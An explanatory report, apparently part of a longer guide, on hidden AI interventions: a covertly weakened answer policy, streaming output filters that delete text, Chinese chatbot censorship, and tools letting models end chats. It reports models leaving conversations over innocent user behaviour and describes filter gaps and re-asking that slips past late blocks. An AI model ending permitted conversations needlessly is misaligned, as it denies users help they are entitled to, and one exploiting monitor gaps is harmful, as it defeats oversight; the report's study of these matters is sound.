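*Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* gives a model a small amount of extra training while leaving nearly all of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the weights and produces a second full-sized model. LoRA, a popular parameter-efficient method, freezes a large grid of weights and trains two thin grids that multiply together to give a correction for the large one. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, while two thin grids of 4,096 by 8 have 65,536 in total, about 0.4 percent as many. Anthropic could have trained such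 a correction on mediocre answers about AI development and switched it on only for flagged requests.

With any of these techniques, a log of which model answered would still list Fable 5, so the programmer who caught Codex using GPT-5.2 would have found nothing wrong. Asking the model about its instructions wouldn't help much either, because steering and fine-tuning add no text to the context.

Critics called the policy sabotage, and some feared that Fable 5 would plant subtle bugs in their code. Anthropic wrote that Claude would "still respond helpfully" and that the safeguard should barely affect anything except the model's usefulness for developing frontier models. But Section 1.5 included no measure of how much worse the answers would be, so outsiders couldn't tell whether an affected engineer would get a slightly worse solution or none at all.

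### How many people it could have affected

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, or 3 in every 10,000 requests if "traffic" means requests. If these were spread evenly, a person who sent 50 requests a day would get a weakened answer about once every two months.

But Anthropic also expected the affected traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. If all of it came from 0.1 percent of organizations, and those organizations used Claude as much as the average customer, the safeguard would affect 30 percent of their requests. If they used it ten times as much, the share would be 3 percent. Most people had almost no chance of getting a weakened answer, while engineers at a few AI companies might have gotten several in a day.

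The 0.03 percent figure was a forecast that nobody outside Anthropic could check. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the system card in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, noted that many people on Twitter confidently claimed the true rate must be much higher. They could not count weakened answers either. The LessWrong writer asked friends who work on AI safety whether their research would trigger the safeguard, and almost none of them could tell.

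### Apparent distress in early prototypes

Anthropic reports in Section 7.6 of the revised system card that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Claude Mythos 5, the version of the model with fewer restrictions, and that the model showed signs of distress. Anthropic compares this to "answer thrashing", a problem it had documented in an earlier model, in which a model keeps trying to give one answer but writes another.

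Anthropic then tracked apparent distress by looking for outward signs and by using probes, which detect patterns in a model's activations. It found that the model showed no more apparent distress with the launched version of the safeguard than without it. Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic reports that it had resolved the central ones by launch.

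These findings concern how the model seemed to fare. They don't establish that it felt anything or measure the quality of its help. The failures suggest that weakening a model can interfere with its reasoning in ways an observer might notice. The launched version presumably caused fewer failures, so users would have had fewer clues that the model had been weakened.

### Apology and visible fallback

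The backlash began within hours of the release. Goldman quotes open-source researchers, a former White House adviser and a former Anthropic employee who had co-led the company's effort to build an AI scientist. Much of the anger was about the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to filter cybersecurity and biology requests openly, but called the hidden safeguard the damaging part.

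Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. It said in a statement to Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and apologized. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes a longer statement that Anthropic posted for developers. In it, Anthropic said that starting that week, flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, and users would see this "every time it happens".

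Anthropic said in the same statement that it had chosen an invisible safeguard because it could release one sooner and target it more narrowly than a visible one. A company spokesperson told Goldman that with the visible replacement, users might see more false positives, meaning harmless requests that the classifiers flag by mistake.

On June 11, Anthropic also rewrote Section 1.5 of the system card to describe the visible fallback. It listed the change at the front of the card and kept the account of how the original safeguard affected the model. Section 1.5 therefore no longer describes the safeguard Fable 5 had on its first day, which readers may not realize unless they check the list.

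The next day, Anthropic had to take Fable 5 offline because the US government had imposed export controls on the model and Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationalities (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The model returned on July 1. If Anthropic replaced the invisible safeguard as promised, the safeguard was in use for a few days at most. It could explain a poor answer from June 9 or 10, but is very unlikely to explain one from August.

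Visible fallback later became more common in routine coding and debugging, when Fable 5 returned with a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged more harmless requests. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that medical and biology questions would trigger 85 percent fewer interventions, and that some users would see about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Axios gave no figure for requests about AI development. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

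### Whether anyone noticed the weakening

Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* gives the impression that researchers discovered the safeguard by using Fable 5. According to Engadget, they found that the model quietly rerouted certain requests to a lesser model, and Anthropic hadn't disclosed this in its documentation.

This account is probably wrong. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in the system card, though not in the launch post. The original design also didn't reroute anything. Engadget names no researcher who found the weakening through testing. Goldman traces the backlash to the paragraph in the system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it. There is no good evidence that anyone outside Anthropic detected the weakening from Fable 5's behavior before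 reading about it.

That doesn't establish that the weakening was undetectable. People had only a few hours with the model before the policy became widely known, and few of them were doing the kind of work the policy covered. They also had nothing to compare their answers with, because the public had never been able to use the same model without the safeguard. One commenter on the LessWrong post similarly argued that foreign AI developers might struggle to recognize a weakened answer if they had never seen a full-strength one.

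After the safeguards became visible, another commenter there asked for possibly incorrect math in a machine learning paper to be checked and fixed, and the request fell back to Opus 4.8. The commenter thought the work was high quality and wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice. The Codex programmer, by contrast, learned to recognize GPT-5.2 quickly, but had spent most of a day with GPT-5.3-Codex before the switch and could feel the difference in speed.

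## Deleting an answer that is already on screen

A weakened answer stays on the screen and looks like any other. A retraction is easier to notice, because the user reads part of an answer and then sees it disappear. Afterward, though, the chat may contain only a short apology, which someone who looked away for twenty seconds would probably take for an ordinary refusal.

### Why forbidden text appears at all

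At 50 tokens a second, a model takes 12 seconds to write a 600-token answer (about 450 words). With streaming, the user starts reading almost immediately and may read text that the filter is about to reject.

Suppose the product checks the answer every 100 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, up to two seconds of unchecked text, or roughly 75 words, can build up on the screen between checks. If the check itself takes half a second, the model writes another 25 tokens before the product can act.

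The product can avoid this by holding text back until the filter has approved it, but then the user waits. For a 600-token answer, and ignoring the time the filter itself needs, the options look like this:

| What the filter checks | When the user sees the text | Wait for the first words | Most unchecked text on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | After the check | 12 seconds | None |
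| The whole answer | As the model writes it | Almost none | 600 tokens |
| Every 100 tokens | After each check | 2 seconds | None |
| Every 100 tokens | As the model writes it | Almost none | 100 tokens |
| Every sentence of about 20 tokens | After each check | 0.4 seconds | None |
| Every token | As the model writes it | Almost none | 1 token |

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the sentence-by-sentence design. Its filter holds each sentence in a buffer and checks it while the model writes the next one, so the user reads about one sentence behind the model. The filter caught 90.5 percent of unsafe answers within their first two sentences, but it also wrongly flagged 7.41 percent of safe answers at some point. That error rate would be intolerable in a consumer product, but it would presumably be much lower in everyday chats, because the test answers came from safety benchmarks.

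Holding text back doesn't entirely prevent retractions. A sentence can look harmless when the product releases it and harmful three sentences later, and by then the product can only leave it or delete it. In *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, Frost (2026) points out that a filter which recognizes a banned pattern after releasing its last piece "cannot recall it". The product can clear the screen, but the user may already have read or copied the text. Frost's software therefore checks each piece before release and withholds the one that would complete the pattern. This works exactly for fixed combinations of words but doesn't catch paraphrases.

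### The price of judging early

Checking every token exposes the least text, but the filter has very little context. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* needed only the first 18 percent of an answer, on average, to perform about as well as a filter given the whole answer. Its operator can set how many suspicious tokens it takes to stop an answer. Raising that number from one to ten increased the share of stopped answers that were harmful from about 84 to 98 percent, but reduced the share of harmful answers caught from about 99 to 91 percent. A higher number also lets the user read more before the answer stops.

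Evidence conflicts on how precisely such filters locate the harmful part. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that in nearly 86 percent of cases, the first token its streaming filter flagged was inside the sentence human reviewers had marked. *NExT-Guard* (2026) tested the same filter on 300 answers and found that it tended to stop them before anything unsafe had appeared, apparently in reaction to keywords. Neither result is conclusive, because the two tests used different answers and each team was evaluating a filter of its own.

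An investigator therefore shouldn't assume that the last words on the screen triggered a deletion. Some filters act on a prediction of what the model will write next. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes one that estimates how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. Its developers trained it by having a model continue unfinished answers many times. With a filter like this, the novelist's poisoning scene could disappear when a character opens a medicine cabinet.

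*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's streaming output classifier, which scores the answer at every token and stops it when the score passes a threshold. The full system, which also checks the user's input, needed 23.7 percent more computing and raised the refusal rate on Claude's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. During an earlier test, the classifier worked correctly, but a mistake in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after an answer had been flagged. At 50 tokens a second, that is about two and a half seconds of text.

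Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced these drawbacks with a two-stage design and filters that need less computing. The first stage screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more computationally intensive second stage. In the final system, the first stage adds very little computation because it reuses calculations the model already makes as it writes. That system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic and used less than a fortieth of the computing that a single large classifier had needed.

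The filter in *PGuard* (2026) also reuses the model's own calculations to score each token. The company running it can choose whether a flag produces a report, interrupts the answer or steers the rest of it. If the company chose steering, the user would not see any text deleted.

### DeepSeek's vanishing answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and its app quickly became the most downloaded in Apple's App Store. In the Fortune article *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, Meyer (2025) reported that when someone asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the app began to type information about the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." It also wrote paragraphs about human rights violations against the Uyghurs and replaced them with the same message.

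Tangermann's *DeepSeek Starts to Explain Tiananmen Square Massacre* describes a screen recording that a Reddit user posted. The user had asked DeepSeek about a well-known photograph of someone with shopping bags standing in front of a column of tanks. DeepSeek produced an answer about the "Tank Man" photograph, but the answer disappeared moments later. The recording is better evidence than a screenshot because it shows both the answer and its removal.

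Deutsche Welle, the German broadcaster, compared languages. Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, put the same questions to the chatbot in English and Chinese:

| Subject | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Taiwan is a sovereign state | 662-word analysis, deleted within seconds | The Chinese government's position |
| "Reeducation camps" in Xinjiang | 677-word answer, deleted after two seconds | A description of "vocational education" centers |
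| Tibet and the Dalai Lama | 800-word history, deleted within two seconds | The Chinese government's position |
| The dissident artist Ai Weiwei | 700-word answer, with no deletion reported | A refusal to discuss specific cases |
| The Tiananmen crackdown | An answer that began and was immediately replaced | The same |

The Chinese answers on Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tibet already followed the official line, so the filter had little to delete. Global Voices' *‘Let’s talk about something else’* (2025) reports that Hong Kong Free Press also received DeepSeek answers, about Taiwan and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, that repeated Beijing's position and stayed on screen. Answers that stay on screen may therefore be as censored as deleted ones.

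DeepSeek deleted its Taiwan answer only after finishing it, and a model writing 50 tokens a second would need almost 18 seconds to write 662 English words. That timing would fit a filter that checks the complete answer. But the Tiananmen answer stopped almost as soon as it began, so DeepSeek must also have been checking some answers partway through.

### What reached the browser

The press tests were small, and reporters could see only the screen. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) also examined the data that the companies' servers sent to the browser. In March 2025, they tested the web apps of the Chinese chatbots DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, Doubao and Baidu-Chat. They wrote 80 sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and asked each version five times in separate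 chats.

DeepSeek blocked 88 of the 240 versions at least once. Of its 230 blocks, 62 percent came after the answer had begun. The rest came before the model wrote anything, either right after the question or after a web search. DeepSeek's screen showed no warning that distinguished early blocks from late ones, or either kind from a refusal by the model. In the data, however, a normal answer ended with the reason "stop" and a blocked one with "content_filter".

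When DeepSeek or Qwen blocked an answer late, the browser had usually received nearly all of it. This is strong evidence that the underlying model would answer the question and that separate software removed the result. Baidu-Chat sent complete answers to the browser but sometimes displayed only a word or two, with no error message. A user would probably have blamed a bad connection.

Asking the same question again often avoided a late block. Across the five services, 349 queries led to a late block at least once, but only 29 did in all five attempts. Early blocks were far more consistent, probably because the user's question stays the same while the model words its answer differently each time, so the forbidden terms don't always appear. DeepSeek's answers to "Who is the leader of China?" were an exception, since a correct answer has to mention Xi Jinping.

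A full answer on the second try is therefore weak evidence against a user's report that the first answer was deleted. It also doesn't show that the company changed its policy between the two tries.

Web searches may have mattered too. Excluding questions it blocked immediately, DeepSeek delivered 88 percent of its answers when it skipped the search and 22 percent when it completed one. Search results could introduce names and events that triggered the filter. But DeepSeek controlled when to search, and it may have searched more often for questions that were already likely to trigger the filter.

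### Censorship in the app and in the model

R1 is an *open-weight* model, meaning that DeepSeek has published the trained network. Anyone can download it and run it on their own computer without DeepSeek's app or filters. If the model answers there but not in the app, the app is probably the cause. If it refuses in both places, the refusal probably comes from training.

Meyer reports that Fortune tried a simple version of this test on a laptop, using a model that DeepSeek had trained to incorporate R1's knowledge. The model answered questions about Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs. It refused a question about whether Xi had done anything bad, though it answered the same question about Donald Trump. These results only hint at how R1 would respond, because R1 is too large for a laptop and the model Fortune used was much smaller and from another family.

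*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two versions of R1. On 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but answers from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon Web Services did not. On 100 questions about American politics, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable. Both started as the same model, so the difference on Chinese subjects probably comes from how one of them was served or modified.

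Other evidence points to training. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examined a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, which normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. When it refused, it often ended its reasoning immediately and apologized. To test whether the missing reasoning caused the refusals, the researchers made the model skip its reasoning on 100 harmless requests, and it refused only three. The model had apparently learned to refuse certain subjects and to leave its reasoning empty when it did.

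*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on nearly all of 99 heavily censored topics, R1 used many more of the relevant keywords in its reasoning than in its final answer. A filter that deletes entire answers wouldn't produce this result, because the answers remained and only the sensitive material was missing. Ablove and colleagues also saw trained refusals in DeepSeek's live app. On 36 occasions, the app's complete answer was the same stock apology, and the data showed no sign of a block.

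DeepSeek's app therefore combined at least two kinds of censorship. The model sometimes refused or left things out, and the filter deleted some of what it did write. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, and notes that independent groups have altered R1's weights and reported that the resulting versions answer political questions without refusing. Censorship trained into the model is harder to remove than a filter, but it isn't permanent.

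A model can also learn a government's position without its developer intending it. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers further trained a model on text scripted by the Chinese state. After 64,000 examples, the model described China as democratic, while a comparison model called it an autocracy. The effect may not be limited to Chinese companies. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet the same political questions in both languages, raters found the Chinese answer more favorable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8 percent of the time.

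### Audits through the API

In the largest comparison of Chinese and American models, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu tested four Chinese and five American models through APIs rather than apps. They asked 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally in 100 separate conversations for each model.

In Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 3 percent. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

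Pan and Xu considered whether the Chinese models were less capable or had learned from different text. The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which counts against lower capability as the main cause. Switching to English reduced refusals somewhat, but the developer's nationality mattered more than the language. This makes deliberate restriction the most plausible explanation, though Pan and Xu say their study can't prove it.

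These figures measure refusals, not retractions. They also don't isolate the underlying model, because a company can run filters on its API. When Pan and Xu tried the products by hand, they found another kind of censorship that the API tests couldn't capture. After certain prompts, Ernie Bot suggested a change of subject and erased the whole conversation from the chat history.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracks DeepSeek over time and also relies on the API, because informal trials suggested that the API reproduced what chatbot users experienced. That may be true of refusals, but if the app deletes an answer that the API delivers, this kind of monitoring will record the answer as a success.

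There is less public evidence about DeepSeek's app after March 2025. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (August 2026) still describes the official app as interrupting or overwriting R1's answers on politically sensitive subjects. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (June 2026) found that R1 still stood out on Chinese topics. Neither paper repeated the browser test or measured how often the app retracts answers. Ablove and colleagues warn that all five services had changed since January 2025, so the percentages they reported are a poor guide to a DeepSeek chat from late 2026.

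### What Chinese rules require

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Article 21 makes violations punishable under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

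Article 14 is the most relevant to retractions. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, and remove it. It must also correct the problem, for instance by retraining the model, and report it to the authorities. A company could comply by deleting a half-finished answer, but the article doesn't require the company to show the answer before checking it. A company willing to make its users wait could check the whole answer first.

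The rules therefore encourage both filtering and training, and the regulator has reported progress on both. According to its account of a 2025 campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, BaiChuan stopped using questionable training data and other companies made their systems better at blocking political and pornographic content. ChatGLM, which refused the fewest questions of the four Chinese models, was also the only one released before the Measures took effect. This suggests that regulation may have increased refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it refused fewer questions.

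### Deletions and halts at Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's Bing Chat was retracting answers two years before DeepSeek's app became famous for it. In February 2023, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose asked Bing Chat to imagine the destructive acts that might appeal to a hidden, darker side of its personality. It wrote a list, then replaced it with a message saying it didn't know enough to discuss the subject. Users reported similar deletions after Microsoft renamed the product Copilot. These accounts show that the chatbot could retract answers, but give little idea of how often it did.

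In late 2024, ChatGPT users found that it couldn't write the name "David Mayer". When it tried, it displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reported the same result for the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Willison (2024) listed three more names: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Many of the six had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. Hood, an Australian mayor, had settled with OpenAI out of court after ChatGPT invented lurid claims about him.

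In most of the "David Mayer" errors, ChatGPT stopped partway through an answer, and the reports don't establish that it also removed the text already displayed. A report in the AI Incident Database attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter on the model's output, and users' experiments support this. 404 Media found that the error appeared even when someone typed "David Mayer" backward and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left. In the forum thread *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, a user asked about a terrorist who had used the name as an alias. ChatGPT wrote the man's real name repeatedly and failed only when the user asked about his aliases.

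Willison also noted that the names caused no problems in OpenAI's API. Together with the consistency of the errors, this is good evidence that the filter was part of the ChatGPT apps and that the underlying model could write the names.

A filter of this kind can't distinguish one David Mayer from another. If the novelist had named a detective David Faber, ChatGPT would have broken off whenever it tried to write the name. The list could also change without notice. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that "David Mayer" worked again by Tuesday, a few days after users discovered the problem, while several other names still caused errors. OpenAI didn't answer The Independent's questions, though it told the Guardian that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Anyone who first tested "David Mayer" on Wednesday would have found nothing wrong and might have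 concluded that the weekend's reports were false.

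## Ending the conversation

When ChatGPT broke off at the name "David Mayer", it also closed the chat. Some Claude models can close a chat too, but they do so with a tool, either because the user asks or because the user has been abusive. With either product, the user can see that the chat accepts no more messages, but may never learn which rule applied or which message triggered it.

### Two ways to close a chat

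A *tool* is an action, such as a web search, that the product's software carries out when the model writes a request in a fixed format. The model reads a description of each tool before it answers. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) quotes the description of `end_conversation`, a tool that Claude Opus 4 could use: it "will close the conversation and prevent any further messages from being sent".

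Software can also close a chat without a request from the model. A classifier might flag the user's message or a half-finished answer, or the chat might reach a limit on its number of messages. A model can process only so much text at once, so a very long chat may also close because it is full, regardless of how the user behaved.

The last few messages are the best visible evidence of what ended a chat. If Claude objects to the user's conduct and warns that the chat may end, and the chat closes when the conduct continues, the tool is the likely cause, because Claude's rules call for a warning before Claude uses it. Outside software probably intervened if an answer stops mid-sentence and a stock error message appears, or if chats end whenever a particular phrase comes up. These signs aren't conclusive. A model can call the tool without giving the required warning, and a classifier can react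 to the same insults that the model has just objected to.

A chat that closes with no reply is ambiguous, because a model can call a tool without writing anything. A record of the tool call in the product's data would be much better evidence than anything on the screen.

Comparing the app with the API is less useful here than it was with "David Mayer". Anthropic introduced its conversation-ending tool in consumer apps, so a hostile conversation that closes in the app might well continue through the API. That would fit either explanation, that the model used the tool or that other software in the app closed the conversation, because the API may lack both the tool and that software.

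### Bing Chat and other products

In 2023, either a classifier or the model itself could end a conversation in Microsoft's Bing Chat, according to Ensign and colleagues. Users extracted what appeared to be the model's instructions, under which it had to stop responding and end the chat when in "confrontation, stress, or tension with the user". That February, Microsoft also capped each chat at five turns. If a chat closed after a sharp exchange on the fifth turn, the user had no good way to tell whether the classifier, the model or the cap had ended it.

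Users complained that Bing Chat ended conversations too often. Ensign and colleagues think this was probably because Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial answers, not to protect the model.

Auren and Seren are subscription chatbots built on Claude to encourage personal growth. Their model can block a user from all conversations, not just the current one, for a period it sets or permanently. The developer reported that in testing, the model imposed long blocks only after abuse or serious violations of the terms of service.

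As of late 2026, there is little public evidence about whether the models in other large chatbots have such a tool. It is therefore harder to tell what closed a chat in one of them than in Claude.

### What Anthropic introduced in August 2025

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced on August 15 that the two models could end conversations in the company's consumer chat apps. Claude could end a chat if the user explicitly asked it to, or if the user persisted with harmful or abusive messages after several attempts to redirect the conversation had failed and there was no hope left of a productive exchange. Anthropic told Claude not to end chats when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

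A user posted an image of the tool's description in July, so at least some chats had the tool before Anthropic announced it. The instructions that Ensign and colleagues summarize from that period are more specific than the announcement. Claude had to give an explicit warning before ending an abusive chat. If the user asked to end the chat, Claude had to confirm that the user understood this was permanent. The exception for people at risk was also broader, covering any potential mental health crisis.

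An ending is permanent only in that the user can't add another message to that conversation. They can start a new one immediately, and other chats on the account are unaffected. They can also edit an earlier message in the closed chat and continue from there in a new branch. Anthropic included this option so that people wouldn't lose long conversations that mattered to them.

Branching is also useful to investigators, including those whose chat closes mid-investigation, as has happened to at least one user. They can return to the message before the ending, change one thing and see whether the chat closes again. If it stays open, that is only weak evidence that the edit made the difference, because the result may be due to chance.

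Anthropic expected the vast majority of users never to notice the feature. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, the reporter tried to provoke Claude into ending a conversation, but it kept chatting. This is consistent with a high threshold, but one attempt isn't enough to tell how high it is.

### The rule in 2026

As Willison noticed, Anthropic dropped the rule for ending chats from its public prompt between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The dropped wording and the rules that Fable 5.1 gave when asked compare with those of 2025 as follows:

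| Source of the rule | When Claude may end the chat | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tool instructions for Opus 4, July 2025 | As a last resort after many attempts to redirect, or at the user's request | An explicit warning |
| Public prompt for Fable 5, June 2026 | When the person becomes abusive or unkind and is mistreating Claude | A single warning |
| Public prompt for Fable 5.1, September 2026 | No mention of the tool | No mention |
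| Fable 5.1's own account, September 2026 | As a last resort after several attempts to redirect, or at the user's request | A clear warning that names the problem |

The Fable 5 passage seems to set a much lower bar than the 2025 rules, because a person can be unkind without being anywhere near an "extreme case". But Fable 5 may have had unpublished instructions that made the tool a last resort, so the public wording alone doesn't establish that Anthropic had made endings easier to trigger.

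In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic replaced the passage with advice on staying steady, telling Claude that it needn't apologize to someone who is unnecessarily rude and shouldn't become more submissive if the person turns abusive. Anyone who read only the public prompts might reasonably have concluded that Fable 5.1 couldn't end a chat.

According to Fable 5.1, its unpublished rules for ending chats come in blocks that follow the core prompt and vary with the features switched on in a session. The rules it described closely match those of July 2025, including the step where the user confirms that the ending is permanent. A model inventing rules from nothing would be unlikely to include that step, so the match makes confabulation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The model could have learned the 2025 rules from the web and misidentified their source, since they had been public for about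 a year and its training data runs to June 2026.

### The case for letting a model leave

Anthropic developed the tool mainly as part of its research on *model welfare*, which asks whether AI models have interests that matter morally and what to do if they might. Before releasing Opus 4, the company tested its preferences and behavior. Anthropic reported three findings:

- The model strongly preferred not to engage with harmful tasks.
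- It showed a pattern of apparent distress when real users sought harmful content.
- It tended to end harmful conversations in simulations that gave it the option.

Anthropic's examples of harmful content were sexual material involving minors and information that would enable large-scale violence. The behavior appeared mostly when users persisted after Claude had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect the conversation, which is also when the last-resort rule allows Claude to end a chat.

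These findings are weak evidence that Claude suffers. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, and a model trained that way would probably show an aversion to them whether or not it felt anything. Anthropic doesn't claim otherwise, and describes itself as "highly uncertain" about Claude's moral status. It argues that a precaution with only minor drawbacks is worthwhile even if the chance of preventing real harm is small. That argument depends heavily on the drawbacks staying minor.

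Some reasons for letting Claude end conversations don't depend on Claude having feelings. Ensign and colleagues speculate that AI systems, like people, are more likely to act out in situations that conflict with their preferences, which would matter more as the systems became more capable. They also warn that an ending can interrupt a valuable conversation, and that users may learn to avoid endings without treating the model any better. Having the tool might also lead a model to expect a distressing conversation and trust the user less. If so, the tool could affect the tone of a chat even if the model never uses it, though nobody has shown that this happens with Claude.

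In October 2026, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a rule on users' abusive behavior toward the company's models, effective November 12. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reported that the rule bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior". Anthropic said the ban would apply only when users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". It doesn't cover ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, or testing and research.

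A novelist can write a torture scene, and a researcher can insult Claude to see what happens, without breaking the policy. Claude could still end either chat, because it has to judge the user's purpose from the text, and a researcher's insults may look exactly like anyone else's.

Ending chats remains Anthropic's primary response to sustained, needless abuse of its models on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026). Sood notes in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026) that the new rule doesn't explicitly mention bans. But a general clause in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lets the company warn users it suspects of violations, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Claude's tool for ending chats closes only one conversation, so a user who suddenly can't send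 messages in any chat has probably run into an account restriction, a usage limit or a fault.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, rejects the premise that AIs might have welfare to protect. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he wrote that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer" and that consciousness very probably requires a living body. He also accused Anthropic of circular reasoning for training Claude on a document that treats Claude's moral status as an open question, then taking Claude's expressed uncertainty about that status as a reason for caution.

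Suleyman worries most that a powerful system trained to believe it may have rights could act on that belief, and that humans might not be able to contain it. He said Microsoft would not adopt comparable welfare measures, in remarks EconoTimes reported on December 1 in *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026).

Anthropic and Suleyman disagree about the risk of letting a model end a chat, as well as about consciousness. Anthropic sees the ability to leave an abusive chat as a small concession while the model's moral status is uncertain. Suleyman thinks it is dangerous to train a model to regard its own welfare as important, even if it has no welfare. His objection applies only weakly to the tool itself, since a company could provide it without telling the model anything about its moral status. It applies more directly to the accompanying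 wording, such as the line in Fable 5.1's prompt that Claude "deserves respectful engagement".

### How often models leave when they can

Ensign and colleagues ran the most detailed study of what models do when they have an exit. Two of the three had ties to Anthropic. Ensign was in its fellows program, and Fish worked there. They tested three kinds of exit:

- a tool that the model could call;
- a fixed string, SWITCHCONVERSATION, that it could write at any point;
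- a question, inserted after a reply, that asked whether it wanted to leave.

To estimate how often models leave conversations in ordinary use, the researchers took real conversations from two collections of ChatGPT logs. They had three open-weight models (from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families) answer every user message, and counted the conversations in which a model left at least once. The share ranged from 0.28 to 32 percent, depending on the model, the method of leaving and the collection.

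Those figures are too high, for two reasons. The earlier replies in each log came from ChatGPT, and the researchers found that models leave more often when another model's replies are in the context. They couldn't fully explain this, but estimated that it could inflate the rates up to fourfold. The inserted question also caused false exits. If a user had been asking Qwen to rephrase one passage after another, Qwen might treat the question as the next passage to rephrase. About 22 percent of the 8,319 exits they examined came from this kind of confusion. After correcting for both problems, they estimated a range of 0.06 to 7 percent.

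To compare more models, they wrote BailBench, a set of 1,630 short prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt with each kind of exit. The median rate of leaving was 1.7 percent for OpenAI's models, 2.2 percent for Anthropic's and 3.9 percent for open-weight models. These rates are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to daily use, because 1,460 of the prompts asked for something harmful.

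The form of the exit strongly affected models' decisions to leave. One small model, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, left 59 percent of the time on 59 harmless prompts when the question listed leaving first, and 11 percent of the time when it listed staying first. Rewording an exit mostly changed how often models left, while switching to a different kind of exit also changed which prompts they left on. These results are hard to interpret as measuring one stable desire to leave, though the researchers point out that people's preferences also shift with the wording of a question.

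The exits weren't real either, and the researchers told the models that their choice would not affect the conversation. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes acted as if the exit were real. In one case it called the tool 13 times, concluded that the attempts had failed, and wrote the story the user had asked for.

Models ended conversations after abuse and harmful requests, but also after some innocent behavior. They left when users correctly pointed out their mistakes, wrote in capital letters, or discussed ordinary bodily functions, and could leave even when the topic was writer's block. The novelist would have reason to worry about a product that acted on every such exit, and the researchers warn against doing so. Anthropic's last-resort rule should prevent most of these endings, but it may also prevent some that there are welfare reasons to allow.

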